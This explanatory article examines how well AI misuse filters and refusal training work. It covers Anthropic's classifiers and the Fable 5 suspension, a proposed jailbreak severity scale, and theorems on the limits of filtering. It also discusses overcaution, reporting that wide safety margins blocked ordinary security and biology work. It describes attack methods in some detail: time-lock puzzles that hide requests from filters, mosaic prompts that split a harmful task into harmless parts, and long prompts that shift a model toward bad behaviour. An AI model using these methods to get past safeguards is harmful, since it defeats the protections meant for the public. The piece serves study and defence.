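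Bounty hunters also aren't the strongest possible attackers. According to a footnote, experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, which had the small classifier in front, although this took substantial effort and automated tools. The final system may be harder to beat, but the bounty results alone aren't enough to establish that it would withstand the same experts.

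The counts are also small. One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is a much lower rate than the old design's 13 in 695,000, but if the two systems were equally strong and attempts were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in seven. The evidence is stronger for the three newer designs combined, which had 8 vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts. Chance would produce that difference from the old design only about one time in 20. So the newer designs are probably stronger than the old one, but how they rank against each other is uncertain.

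The refusal rate of 0.05% comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, starting on December 1, 2025. The paper compares it with the 0.38% from 2025, but the researchers' rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so most of the improvement came before the probes and the cascade. An average over all traffic also doesn't show who gets blocked. If, hypothetically, one exchange in 1,000 came from a working chemist and all the false positives fell on chemists, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean that the filter blocked half of their requests. The real figure is surely much lower, but Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe on its own flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did.

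### What the filters leave out

These results apply to only a few topics. The classifiers in both papers cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For Fable 5, Anthropic added classifiers for cybersecurity, extended the existing ones to most of biology and chemistry, and covered distillation (using one model's answers to train a competing model).

Most of the failures in public chatbots concern other things, such as school shootings, extreme diets or a month-long delusion. Even within computer crime, Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers exclude fraud, scams without malware and the theft of cryptocurrency wallets, though the company has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics. The cybersecurity rules forbid help with digital sabotage of a power grid, but they don't clearly cover plans to attack a substation in person, like those GAO obtained.

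Anthropic chose these topics because a single successful jailbreak could do enormous damage. That is a sensible use of limited effort, but 1,700 hours of testing on weapons questions doesn't measure how well Claude protects a depressed teenager. The method would transfer to a topic like dieting advice, since anyone can write rules about it. It is less clear whether the classifier would be as accurate, because whether a diet is healthy or dangerous often depends on who is asking.

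### Fable 5 and its safety margin

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity organisations the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos 5. Flagged requests went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the system notified the user. Anthropic also limited Fable's help with developing advanced language models. It first planned to hide from users when this happened, but reversed that decision after a backlash, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*.

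Anthropic made the safety margin, the band of probably harmless requests that its classifiers block anyway, much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. To see why this helps, suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier scores requests from 0 to 100, that dangerous ones score at least 80, and that a certain jailbreak lowers a request's score by 30 points. If the filter blocks everything above 60, the jailbreak lowers a dangerous request from 80 to 50 and gets it through. If the filter blocks everything above 40, it still catches that request, but it also blocks every harmless request that scores between 40 and 60.

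Before the launch, outside attackers spent more than 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak. One of Anthropic's partners tried harmful requests with 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests. However, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing.

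Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to both models, including that of the company's own foreign employees. The order was an export control, a legal limit on what technology foreigners can receive. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

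Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, and trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour the report described. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 became available again the next day, 19 days after the order.

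The 99% figure measures the filter against one technique that its developers had already seen. Attackers blocked from using that technique may try others, and the figure doesn't measure how well the filter stops those. The episode does show that a large developer can close a known gap in about two weeks if it is willing to inconvenience programmers.

### Did the bypass matter?

Anthropic argued that the bypass hardly mattered. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its own small models. If so, the bypass gave an attacker nothing they couldn't have got from a weaker model without one. In Anthropic's terms, the attack got into the safety margin but didn't reach the dangerous requests behind it.

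The company also objected to the standard that the order implied, arguing that if one narrow jailbreak were reason enough to recall a model, no large developer could release one. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says the company suspects that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is "not currently possible" for any developer, and that it expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to keep most jailbreaks narrow, make universal ones require a lot of resources to find, and monitor use closely enough to shut down an attack that succeeds.

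The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, was more concerned. Anthropic had judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without safeguards. The Center reasoned that if people could easily bypass those safeguards, Fable 5 could pose the same foreseeable risk, and that governments do intervene when other technologies pose risks of that size.

Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these outputs were harmless, since anyone could have got them elsewhere, but the Center's argument depends on whether the technique would also have worked for tasks that only Fable 5 could do. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such capabilities. On the published evidence Anthropic was probably right, but much of that evidence comes from Anthropic. The company also reports that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation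 tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

The government had at most three days between the launch and the order, which was too little time to settle this. According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of the concern. Officials had no agreed way to tell a trivial jailbreak from a catastrophic one, so they had to choose between doing nothing and taking the model away from everybody.

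### Grading a jailbreak

Anthropic's answer was to propose a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
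- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think the formula understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets a 0, however broad or easy it is. Based on Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass would score 0.

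The capability gain from a jailbreak depends on what else is available at the time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software, which became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This is reasonable for a single flaw that people have had years to fix, but it works less well for capabilities in general. If five companies release models that can all help with the same dangerous attack, and someone jailbreaks each of them, no single jailbreak adds anything beyond the other four. Each could therefore score zero even though the public is in much more danger than before. A better baseline would be what attackers could do without any jailbroken model. The draft compares a jailbreak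 with "publicly deployed resources", and it should specify whether these include other companies' poorly guarded models.

Even so, a rough scale is better than none. It measures how much an attacker gains, which a count of successful jailbreaks does not. With such a scale, Anthropic and the government could have disagreed about something specific in June.

### The price of caution

The wide margin immediately affected security professionals, the people who would use such a model to protect everyone else's software. According to SC Media, Valentina Palmiotti, who heads offensive security research at IBM's X-Force, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even "tangentially cyber related", including reading a blog post. Another researcher said that asking it to write secure code triggered the safeguards.

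Biologists were affected more, because Anthropic had blocked almost their entire subject. Its reason was that good and bad uses of biology can look much the same. To develop captopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked all work on toxins would have blocked that research too. Anthropic says its alternative was to hold the whole model back for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Programmers and lawyers therefore got Fable 5 sooner, but biologists got a less useful model.

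The August update applied the 2025 method again with better rules, and cut biology-related fallbacks to a weaker model by about 85%. With advice from experts, Anthropic described harmless uses in much more detail. Most of the gain went to people asking about symptoms, lab results or homework. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model, so it remained of little use for professional drug development. For that work, Anthropic has set up a programme that gives vetted scientists access to Mythos with looser biology filters.

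An 85% cut in fallbacks is an improvement only if the filter still catches what it should. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement doesn't give the catch rates before and after the change. Publishing both rates would show how much of the cut came from greater accuracy and how much from blocking less.

The same issue arises with cybersecurity. In *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September 1, Anthropic announced that the new model's filters produce 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction comes from a policy change: Anthropic now lets Fable find software vulnerabilities, though it still redirects requests to write code that exploits them. The filters could therefore stop blocking requests to find vulnerabilities without the classifier having to get better at distinguishing harmful requests from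 harmless ones. Finding vulnerabilities was also most of what the Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to do in June, and Anthropic was advertising it as a feature less than three months after the government took the model offline.

This was probably the right decision, since defenders need to find flaws before they can fix them. It suggests that much of a filter's downside depends on what the company chooses to block, and that the first version blocked too much. External testers found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak in Fable 5.1.

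Blocked requests also lost Anthropic business. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Customers also lost some privacy. With Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Businesses with confidential data disliked this, and Anthropic is now building a system that lets them keep the records in their own cloud storage.

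A 1% increase in running costs from the extra computation would be small compared with the loss of a customer, or with the 19 days in which nobody could use Fable 5. The safeguards also take a lot of staff time. In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on them by moving people from other teams.

A bigger drawback is that filters can delay the release of new models. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The six-week delay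 in that headline is a separate measure, which postpones the training of Anthropic's next model so that the company can make its models harder to steal and improve their alignment (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

A more capable model needs a better filter just to keep the risk the same, so the pause does not mean that the existing classifiers had become worse. A filter that lets through one dangerous request in a thousand may be good enough for a model that can help an attacker only a little, but much too weak for one that can do most of the attacker's work. Amodei's passage gives no figure for the standard, so outsiders can't tell how far short the classifiers fell. Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others, which suggests that it expects to close at least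 part of the gap with more engineering.

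## Can any filter be proved to stop all harmful content?

In general, no filter can be proved to stop all harmful content. Since 2023, computer scientists have published several proofs that certain kinds of filters must let some harmful content through or block some harmless content. The proofs rule out the highest grade of robustness, in which nobody can beat the filter. They don't establish how much time or money an attack on a real chatbot takes, and some concern models that nobody has built.

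In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) used cryptography to prove limits on both input and output filters. Their argument depends on a technique that cryptographers invented in the 1990s for a different purpose.

### Puzzles that take time to solve

A time-lock puzzle is a mathematical puzzle that is quick to create but takes a set amount of time to solve, however many computers the solver has. Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced it in 1996 as a way to send a message into the future.

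Their puzzle uses a number *n*, which is the product of two large primes, *p* and *q*. The solver receives *n* and a starting number *r*, and has to compute

r^(2^t) mod n

where "mod *n*" means the remainder after division by *n*. The solver squares *r*, takes the remainder, squares that, and so on, *t* times. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. The creator has a shortcut, because anyone who knows *p* and *q* can first shrink the exponent to its remainder after division by (*p* − 1)(*q* − 1).

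If *p* = 7, *q* = 11, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, then *n* = 77. The solver's ten squarings give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. The creator divides 2^10, or 1,024, by 6 × 10 = 60, gets a remainder of 4, and computes 2^4 = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can feasibly recover them from *n*.

Nobody has proved that solvers have no shortcut of their own. Cryptographers assume there is none because decades of work haven't found one. However, a large enough quantum computer could find the primes and break this version.

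### Hiding a request from a faster filter

Suppose an input filter runs much faster than the model it protects. Ball and colleagues prove that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a way of generating harmful prompts that this filter can't tell apart from the innocent ones. Because the filter has to let the innocent prompts through, it will let harmful ones through too.

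The proof has four steps:

1. A program that writes text makes random choices among possible next words. Ball and colleagues design a way of making these choices that lets a reader work backwards from the finished text to the random numbers behind it.
2. The attacker replaces the random numbers with a time-lock puzzle and a harmful request, which the attacker has encrypted using the puzzle's solution as the key. Until someone solves the puzzle, both look like random numbers.
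3. The program therefore produces a prompt that looks like any other innocent prompt.
4. The model recovers the numbers, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and answers it. The filter runs out of time before it can do the same.

If the puzzle takes *t* steps, the theorem covers filters that take fewer than roughly *t*^ε steps, for some ε between 0 and 1. For example, if ε were one half and the model spent a million steps on the puzzle, the theorem would cover filters that take fewer than about a thousand steps, but not a filter that takes half as long as the model.

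Besides time-lock puzzles, the proof assumes one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Step 4 also requires a model that checks its prompts for hidden puzzles, and no developer has a reason to build such a model. Ball and colleagues call this behaviour contrived, but argue that a filter made by outsiders should work for any model, so one counterexample is enough. That is a good argument against a regulator relying on a filter around a model it can't inspect, but it matters less to a developer that trained the model itself.

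The theorem also doesn't cover output filters. Once the model has decrypted a request for a bomb recipe, it answers in plain text, and an output filter can read the recipe.

### Output filters, and filters that rewrite

Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter uses more computation than the model. Their measure of harm reflects what eventually happens when someone uses an answer, and neither the model nor the filter has access to it. They show that, for any model, there could be a malicious counterpart and a measure of harm such that the counterpart's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the original model's answers.

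The proof uses the same trick. The malicious model hides harmful content in the random choices it makes when generating its answer, and locks that content with a puzzle that takes too long for any efficient filter to solve. The answer still counts as harmful because the measure of harm has no such time limit.

The theorem applies only when harm is very hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that if judging an answer is easy, building an output filter is trivial. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. A chemist can recognise a recipe for nerve gas by reading it, so the theorem gives little reason to doubt the filters Anthropic builds for such recipes. The theorem is more worrying if the model itself might be hiding something from the people who check its work.

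A filter could also rewrite a suspicious prompt instead of blocking it. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), the later conference version of the work, gives a theorem about such filters. It uses watermarks, which are hidden statistical signals that survive certain kinds of editing. If a filter may make only those kinds of edits, an attacker can watermark a prompt, and a model built to respond to the watermark will give a harmful answer unless the filter blocks the prompt outright. The filter has no good way to decide which prompts to block, because watermarked prompts look like innocent ones.

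This attack requires the attacker and the model to share a secret key, so the model is effectively part of the attack. No known watermark survives every possible edit. A filter that replaced each prompt with its own short summary might remove the watermark, but it would also lose details that honest users care about.

*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about filters that rewrite prompts, without relying on cryptography. If every prompt is scored by how dangerous the model's answer would be, scores below 50 might count as safe. The filter must leave safe prompts unchanged, and small changes in a prompt must lead to only small changes in the rewritten version. If safe prompts shade gradually into unsafe ones, the filter leaves prompts scoring 49.9 and 49.99 unchanged, so it can't alter the prompt that scores exactly 50, even though that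 prompt isn't safe. Under further assumptions, some prompts scoring above 50 also stay unsafe after rewriting.

This argument requires gradual change, but a filter that simply blocks makes a sudden jump. Bhatt and colleagues also prove versions without this requirement, though they say their results don't rule out better training, different model designs or defences that give up some usefulness.

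### Harm from harmless parts

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) point out in *LLM Censorship* that an attacker may not need to hide anything, because they can ask for the parts of something harmful separately and combine them themselves. Ransomware, for instance, encrypts a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them, but each function in the program can be harmless by itself, as file encryption is in backup software. If each request comes in a separate conversation, a filter that checks one conversation at a time will correctly allow them all.

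Glukhov and colleagues call this a mosaic prompt. They credit the idea to Isaac Asimov, who wrote a story in which several robots each do something that seems innocent and together poison a human.

In the extreme case, a filter that allows only two different answers could still leak any text, one binary digit at a time. At eight digits per character, a page of 3,000 characters would take 24,000 answers. This is a real gap in the mathematical guarantee, but someone willing to collect that many answers could look for the information in a library instead.

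The more practical version also has a limit, because the person has to know which parts to ask for and how they fit together. Mosaic prompts should therefore help an expert more than a novice. Much of the value of GAO's attack plans came from assembling the parts, and a filter can still try to catch that step. However, Glukhov and colleagues note that the model may also explain how the parts fit together.

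A developer can look for patterns across conversations, which is one reason Anthropic keeps records for 30 days, but it can't see what the same person asks other companies' chatbots. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is a computer security problem, not just a machine-learning one, and recommend measures such as access controls and monitoring of users. That seems right, since even a better classifier can't detect harm if each answer is harmless on its own.

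### Same words, different intentions

A dual-use request is hard to filter even when it arrives in a single message. Suppose a security engineer asks a chatbot to write code that demonstrates a flaw in her company's web server. She needs the code to confirm that the flaw is real and, later, that her repair works. A criminal who wants to break into the server can ask for the same code in the same words, so a filter that reads only the text must treat both requests alike.

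If 1,000 people send this request and 10 of them are criminals (both numbers are invented), a filter that blocks it makes 990 false positives, and one that allows it makes 10 false negatives. More generally, if a share *p* of the people sending a given text mean harm, no filter that sees only the text can have an error rate below the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. A larger classifier or better training data won't change this, because the engineer and the criminal send the same text.

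The company can still decide which error is worse. In this example, blocking makes sense only if helping one criminal does more than 99 times as much damage as refusing one engineer. Anthropic's safety margin reflects this kind of judgment about biology, where the damage could be enormous.

But blocking also creates safety risks. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) argue in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that somebody may have needed the withheld answer to recognise a danger or fix it. For example, if a filter blocks the help an engineer needs to test a security repair, the server may remain open to attack.

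Most requests are easier to judge than this one. The supposed 13-year-olds in the Center for Countering Digital Hate's test had already hinted at violence, so their words revealed their intent. The limit applies only where honest and dishonest people write the same thing, but dishonest people can choose to do so. If a filter lets through anyone who claims to be a security engineer, criminals will make the same claim. Checking with the employer is more reliable, so vetted-access programmes can separate cases that a classifier can't.

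### Long prompts and rare behaviour

Refusal training also has a theoretical weakness. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proves that, under certain assumptions, a long enough prompt can draw out any behaviour that a model still has some chance of producing, however small.

They treat the model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

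P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the badly behaved part before anyone has written a prompt. Training can make α tiny. But a language model continues whatever text it receives, and text that is more typical of P₋ shifts the weight towards P₋, much as a detective who reads more of an anonymous letter grows surer of who wrote it. If each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, then after *n* sentences the odds are

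α / (1 − α) × e^(βn)

The second factor grows exponentially, so it eventually outweighs any fixed α above zero. Wolf and colleagues estimate from experiments with Meta's Llama models that the natural logarithm of 1/α is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20. The table uses the low end of each range, 18 and 5.

| Sentences in the prompt | Weight of the badly behaved part |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 66 million |
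| 1 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 5% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 5 | 99.9% |

With these numbers, if training made the bad behaviour a million times rarer, the attacker would have to write only about three more sentences. In one experiment, a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to be agreeable stopped being agreeable after roughly the three sentences that the theory predicted.

That assumption is harmless because any mixture of text can be divided into better and worse parts. The other assumptions matter more. The badly behaved part has to stay bad whatever the prompt, and each new sentence has to keep providing evidence that distinguishes that part from the well-behaved one. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract the two parts from a real model, so they measured substitutes for them. They also tested traits and opinions such as agreeableness and hostility to immigration. The theorem covers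 only the next sentence, which is enough for a model to become rude, but giving correct instructions for a weapon takes knowledge and many sentences.

Wolf and colleagues point out that in a conversation, the model's own refusals become part of the text and shift it back towards good behaviour, so the attacker needs more words. Attackers also need longer prompts against better-trained models, so a limit on prompt length could in theory serve as a safeguard. But based on the figures in the table, the limit would have to be about three sentences, and few customers would pay for a model with that restriction. A more promising suggestion is to control the model's internal states while it runs.

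The theorem applies only to the model itself, so a separate input filter might well detect a prompt full of sentences showing bad behaviour. No prompt can produce a behaviour whose probability is exactly zero, which is part of the appeal of removing harmful material before training.

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, tested the two safeguards together by putting filters around models whose training had made harmful answers rarer without eliminating them. As the filters got more computation, the rate of harmful answers fell and then levelled off above zero. This is weak evidence that the rate can never reach zero, because the researchers identified harmful answers by keywords, which could count harmless answers containing dangerous-sounding words, and because their filters were much simpler than the ones Anthropic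 and OpenAI describe.

### Perfect in theory, useful in practice

Amer and colleagues give the clearest account of what these impossibility results rule out. They call a rule decidable if some algorithm can correctly determine, for every possible text, whether the text follows the rule. They prove that if a model can produce any text of finite length, a perfect output filter exists if and only if the rule is decidable. The "only if" direction is almost immediate, because a perfect filter would itself be such an algorithm.

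A filter can perfectly enforce a list of banned phrases, although the list would miss most harm. A ban on programs that would ever do damage is undecidable, because a program might do damage only if a long calculation finishes, and no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a calculation will finish. Any filter for such a ban therefore misclassifies infinitely many texts.

This result is less serious than it sounds, because all of those texts could be ones that nobody will ever write. Amer and colleagues show that their theorem puts no minimum on the average error. For any target above zero, some filter blocks everything forbidden and wrongly blocks less than that share of ordinary answers. Real chatbots also have a maximum answer length, so they have finitely many possible answers, and a perfect filter exists in principle as an extremely long list. Engineers can't write that list, so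 its existence is no more useful to them than the impossibility theorem.

A low average error isn't enough against attackers, because they look for the inputs that the filter gets wrong. If *a* is the share of uses that come from attackers, *s* is their chance of success and *L* is the smallest loss from a success, the expected loss per use is at least *a* × *s* × *L*. Suppose one use in 100,000 is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed and each success does $10 million of damage. The expected loss is then at least $1 per use, even if the filter almost never makes a mistake with other users. A better filter lowers *s*, but none of the theorems gives the value of *s* for a real chatbot. The proofs are consistent with both Anthropic's older classifiers and its newer ones, which took skilled attackers much longer to beat.

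Computer security has lived with a similar result since the 1980s, when Fred Cohen proved that no algorithm can decide whether a program is a virus. People still run antivirus software, because it catches most of the viruses they are likely to meet. Spam filters are also incomplete, and email would be miserable without them. (One early use for computational puzzles was to make spammers spend computing time on every message, which stops nobody but makes sending millions expensive.)

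The comparison with spam filters is fair for much of what chatbots refuse to do, but weaker for biological weapons. A missed spam message wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, so a filter that misses one in a hundred is excellent. If a single missed answer could contribute to a pandemic, the same miss rate might be unacceptable, and the developer would need other safeguards however good the filter was. Amer and colleagues suggest setting a tolerated error rate for a stated kind of use and attacker, instead of promising that a system will never produce something. They also point out that perfect enforcement is possible where the harm is a specific action that software can observe and stop. For example, a program can reliably prevent an assistant from sending money without having to understand why the assistant is trying to send it.

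Ball and colleagues tested whether their theory matters in practice by running 1,097 known jailbreak prompts through two small, freely available input filters. Llama Guard 2 let through 34% and ShieldGemma 79%. With attacks modelled on the time-lock idea, Llama Guard 2 let through 66% to 88% and ShieldGemma 78% to 92%. The researchers also got past the safeguards of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and published two examples, including one in which the model gave tips for betting on football.

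So the gap in computing power between filter and model is a real weakness, at least for small filters. The experiment is less informative about large developers' systems, which use several layers and bigger classifiers. It also counted everything that got past the filters, without checking whether the models' answers would have helped anyone do harm.

### Where judgment has to sit

Ball and colleagues draw the broad conclusion from their theorems that a system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. If a weaker system outside a capable model decides what is safe, the model can handle things that the weaker system can't follow. Many of the small filters that vendors sell are in this position. Judgment may therefore have to be part of the capable model.

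Ball and colleagues use this to criticise the "Scientist AI" proposed by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, which would explain the world without pursuing goals and could check the plans of AI systems that do pursue them. They argue that the Scientist AI would need to be about as capable as the system it oversees to check it reliably, and that it is then unclear why anyone would use the untrusted system at all. One possible reason is that the Scientist AI is designed not to act, and people will still want a system that can book flights or run experiments.

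The 2026 version concludes that filtering requires computing resources comparable to the model's own, as well as access to its internals, and that the resources invested in safety "must match or exceed those invested in capability". This goes further than the theorems. The input-filter theorem shows only that filters much faster than the model fail for some models. It doesn't follow that a good filter for a particular model needs as much computing power as the model.

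Moving judgment inside the model, as refusal training already does, also has the drawback that Wolf and colleagues describe. A prompt that changes how the model behaves can also change its judgment. An outside filter is less capable, but its judgment doesn't have to change with the conversation.

Activation probes fall in between. They use the model's own computation, so they aren't limited to what a small program could work out from the text. If a model has to decode a hidden request before answering it, the decoded request probably leaves some trace in the activations. Anthropic's probe-based system has the access to the model's internals that Ball and colleagues call for, and it uses a small fraction of the compute they thought necessary, but there is no proof that it will always work.

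## Does the problem start with social media text in the training data?

Social media text is only part of the problem. It can teach a model to be abusive, and extra training on it can weaken the model's refusals. But dangerous technical knowledge comes mostly from scientific and technical writing. Small models trained only on clean text have also sometimes been harder to make safe. Filtering the training data has worked much better at keeping out dangerous knowledge than at preventing bad behaviour.

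### How much of the training text is social media?

The critics' claim fits one well-known model. In its 2022 paper on PaLM, then its largest language model, Google reported that social media conversations made up half of the training text. Filtered web pages made up 27% and books 13%.

Other models were trained on far less social media text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced GPT-2, a model trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. The GPT-2 paper, quoted in service-science.info's *Annotated Bibliography Item*, explains that OpenAI collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to, if the link had received at least 3 karma (Reddit's score for how much other users liked a post). Reddit users therefore selected GPT-2's training text but didn't write most of it.

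Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, broke down the contents of the Pile, a public dataset used to train several open models. Social text made up 1.2%, biomedical papers 14.9% and computer code 19.1%. In Dolma, an open dataset of about three trillion tokens from 2024, Reddit's share was about 3%. Some newer mixtures have no separate social media portion. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, for example, started from web pages selected for educational value, a programmers' question-and-answer site, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. The true share of social text is probably higher in all of these datasets, because general collections of web pages also contain forum threads and comment sections.

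Developers value social media text as training material. In 2024 Reddit agreed to let Google and OpenAI use its posts, and Reuters reported that the Google deal was worth about $60 million a year. The programmers' site Stack Overflow made deals with the same two companies. But these deals don't show how much of a model's training text comes from people's conversations.

Outsiders can't tell whether the training data of most current models resembles PaLM's or the Pile. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues noted in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that several large developers had mentioned filtering their data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how well it worked. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is not much more specific. It lists duplicates, sexual content and personal information as things the developer filtered out, but gives no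 amounts, and it leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to the future.

### Insults and instructions

A model can learn both tendencies and facts from its training text. Social media has plenty of examples of people insulting, flirting with and manipulating each other, or encouraging crash diets, so a model can learn these tendencies from it. Dangerous facts, such as how a virus spreads between mammals, are in papers, manuals and textbooks.

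O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the nonprofit EleutherAI and the UK's AI Security Institute, built a filter to remove text about dangerous biology. The vast majority of what it removed from the last stage of training came from a database of scientific papers and from general web pages, with far more from the papers. This result is partly circular, because they had trained the filter mostly on scientific documents. Still, deleting every post from X and Reddit would leave almost all of those papers in the training data.

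Even rude text comes largely from sources other than social media. Researchers call text toxic if it is hateful, insulting or otherwise likely to drive people out of a conversation, and they usually measure this with an automatic scorer. Longpre and colleagues found the most profane, toxic and sexual material in the Pile's books, which contain strong language and erotic scenes. They then trained several models, each with a different part of the Pile left out. Each model had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned.

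| Part removed | Share of the Pile | Change in toxic output | Change in ability to recognise toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 1.2% | +0.4% | +0.1% |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | +4.2% | −0.4% |
| Books | 6.9% | −6.2% | −1.3% |
| Web pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −5.2% | −1.5% |
| General web pages | 26.9% | −2.1% | −1.9% |

Removing the social media text made almost no difference. It was such a small part of the Pile that a large effect would have been surprising, and the researchers trained only one model per row, so some of these changes may be noise. The table doesn't show what would have happened to PaLM without half of its data. It is evidence against blaming social media alone, because removing books and removing linked web pages reduced toxic output the most.

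Many of the failures in public chatbots also have no obvious source in abusive posts. A comparison of long-range rifles could come from any hunting magazine. During Allan Brooks's month of delusion, the chatbot encouraged and praised him, and it is hard to think of a class of posts that OpenAI could have deleted from the training data to prevent this.

### Why refusal training leaves the behaviour in place

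The critics have a stronger case when they say that safeguards only hide what a model has learned. Pretraining uses billions or trillions of tokens. Refusal training is much shorter, and it changes the model's parameters only enough to make it decline the training examples. The smallest change that achieves this is usually to make a refusal the most likely start of a reply. The parts of the model that could write the harmful answer remain, because the training doesn't require removing them.

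This problem was known before ChatGPT. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) reported that further training on cleaner text made models less toxic when they wrote without a prompt, but that a prompt could still draw out toxic text. The paper asked whether a model can fully "forget" what it learned in pretraining. Researchers later examined the insides of models and found that safety training bypasses the mechanisms that produce toxic text but leaves them in place. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) starts from that finding.

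Maini and colleagues showed how easily refusal training can be undone. They gave a model with 1.7 billion parameters ordinary pretraining and then refusal training, after which it complied with almost no harmful requests. Then they fine-tuned it, training it further on a small set of harmless school mathematics problems, and it complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. Mathematics problems can't teach a model to write malware, so it must have already had that ability.

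A safety filter has an advantage here, because fine-tuning the model doesn't change a separate filter. But jailbreaks are still worth looking for, because suppression leaves the model's ability intact. Someone who gets past every safeguard can use that ability, which wouldn't be possible if the developer had kept it from forming.

### Models trained on 4chan and X

If toxic posts caused the problem, a model trained on more of them should be harder to make polite. Li and colleagues tested this with posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse. They trained a series of models with about a billion parameters each on the same clean web text, plus enough 4chan posts to make up 0% to 25% of the total, in steps of five percentage points. They trained each version twice to reduce the influence of chance.

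As expected, the models became more toxic as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose to 20%. The researchers then tried to correct them, with surprising results. They used activation steering, which finds the direction in a model's internal numbers that corresponds to toxicity and pushes the numbers the other way as the model writes. The table gives the toxicity of the models' answers on one benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 100.

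| Training text | No steering | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | 41.40 | 36.30 | 28.31 | 19.82 |
| 10% from 4chan | 49.50 | 16.25 | 8.19 | 2.63 |

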